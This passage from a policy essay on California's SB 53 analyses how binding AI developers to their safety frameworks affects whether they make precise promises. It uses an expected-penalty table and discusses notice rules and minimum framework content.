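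Before SB 53, nobody had the authority to decide whether a developer had broken its own framework. Now the attorney general can ask a court to rule on it. For a large company, the ruling could matter more than the fine, because customers and investors could rely on it instead of weighing the company's claims against its critics'.

But a binding framework also makes precise promises riskier, even for a developer that means to keep them. Suppose a precise promise earns a developer trust worth 0.5 units a year. A sincere developer has a 5% chance each year of breaking it by mistake and being penalised. An insincere developer plans to break it every year and has a 50% chance each year of being caught and penalised. Either developer gains from making the promise if its expected yearly penalty is less than 0.5 units.

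| Loss from a proven breach | Sincere developer's expected loss | Insincere developer's expected loss | Who makes the precise promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 | Both |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Only the sincere developer |
| 12 | 0.6 | 6 | Neither |

A moderate penalty for breaking a precise promise helps readers tell which developers intend to keep their promises, because only those developers will make a precise one. If the penalty is very large, even they will use vague language, and readers can no longer tell them apart from the rest. Anthropic's thin compliance document for SB 53 might be an early sign of this, although that law's penalties are small.

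The law could excuse minor breaches that a developer finds, reports and fixes itself. This would make honest mistakes less risky without helping insincere developers, so sincere ones could make precise promises even if the penalty for deliberate breaches were larger. SB 53's good-faith exception does not excuse such breaches, because it applies to what developers say, not to whether they follow their frameworks.

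SB 53 also makes it easy for developers to drop a promise that is hard to keep. A company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could weaken a safeguard almost a month before telling the public. Requiring notice before a weaker promise takes effect would prevent this delay. An exception for urgent changes would still be reasonable if they strengthened the safeguards.

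### Should the law set minimum content?

The most direct way to fix vague frameworks is to specify what they must contain. SB 53 lists ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security for model weights, but a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. A stricter rule could require each framework to name the tests, the result that counts as crossing a threshold, the safeguards that must follow and the person who decides.

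There are good arguments against writing too much into law. Singer and colleagues warn that AI changes so quickly that governments that act too early may entrench policies that do not work. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model the risks, so a compulsory method could be a poor one. Charnock and colleagues admit that developers might treat any proposed standard as the most they need to do, and Bogen fears that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise".

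These objections are stronger against a law that sets the tests and thresholds than against one that makes developers state their own. Under the second kind of law, a company could still choose a threshold too high for any model to reach. But it would have to publish the number, and scorers, customers and regulators could compare it with rivals' numbers and hold the company to it, as critics did with xAI's limit for lying.
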